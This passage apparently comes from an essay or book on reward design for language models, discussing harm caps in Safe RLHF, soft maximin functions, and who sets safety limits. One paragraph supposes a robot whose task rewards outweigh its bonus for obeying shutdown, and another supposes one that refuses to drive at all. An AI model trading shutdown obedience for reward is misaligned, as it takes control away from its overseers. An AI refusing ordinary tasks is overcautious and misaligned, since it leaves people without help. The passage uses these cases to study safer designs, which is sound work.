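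A fixed λ would have the same weakness as the penalty for Person B's missing family hours, because a high enough reward could outweigh it. Capping each answer's harm score would exclude harmful answers however high their reward.

A cap on the average harm score is looser than a cap on each answer's score. If half of all answers score −1 and the other half score 1, the average is zero because the harmless answers offset the harmful ones. The developer can prevent this by counting every negative score as zero. Even then, average harm may exceed the cap after training, because λ, the weight on the harm penalty, is no longer adjusted and users may ask questions that lead to more harm than the training questions did.

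Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) questioned whether to use caps at all in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They studied simple simulated agents that received one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects. In one task, an agent could reach its goal in six moves if it left doors open behind it, or eight if it closed them, with a penalty for every door left open. An existing method first brought the side-effect reward up to a threshold and then maximised the task reward. They argued that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and that people's concern for a value may fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed level.

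They therefore tried smooth functions, including one that turns a gain of x into ln(x + 1) and a loss of x into 1 − exp(x), then adds the results. A gain of about 4.6 on one objective offsets a loss of 1 on the other, but offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. The function therefore acts almost like a limit on large losses while still allowing small trade-offs. In their tests, agents using it learned faster than agents using the threshold method. The agents moved around small grids, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

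Some limits may need strict priority. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that should always obey an instruction to shut down. If it gets a bonus of 50 for obeying and 10 for each task it completes, the reward for finishing six more tasks exceeds the bonus, and enough tasks would outweigh any larger bonus too. They therefore propose a lexicographic ranking that puts obedience first. They acknowledge that such rules are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that gave "do not kill" strict priority might refuse to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

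None of these limits solves the problem of forced comparisons. A cap prevents the system from trading away too much safety, but answers A, A+ and B may all be harmless enough to pass it, and the system then chooses among them by their helpfulness scores. If raters had to pick the more helpful answer each time, those scores contain the same invented preference as before, even where people had no ranking.

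### Who sets the cap

In Safe RLHF, the developer sets the cap on harm and writes the raters' guidelines on what counts as harm, while the raters' judgements determine the harm scores. The cap is therefore self-imposed only for the developer, and is an external constraint for a user who would accept more risk in return for more candour.

Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers in their review did not say which group's values a system should follow. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback was an exception, stating that the model reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's raters and researchers. Li describes a study in which participants from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules that differed from those of developers. Li favours giving such groups a say, but warns that the results would depend on whether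 a community has the institutions to organise the discussion.

Wang describes a different division of labour in a study of how to allocate donated livers. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances each produced. They eliminated every rule that was worse than another on at least one count and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A chatbot's developer could do something similar by training versions with different caps and publishing how helpful and harmful each one is, so the people affected could choose between them.
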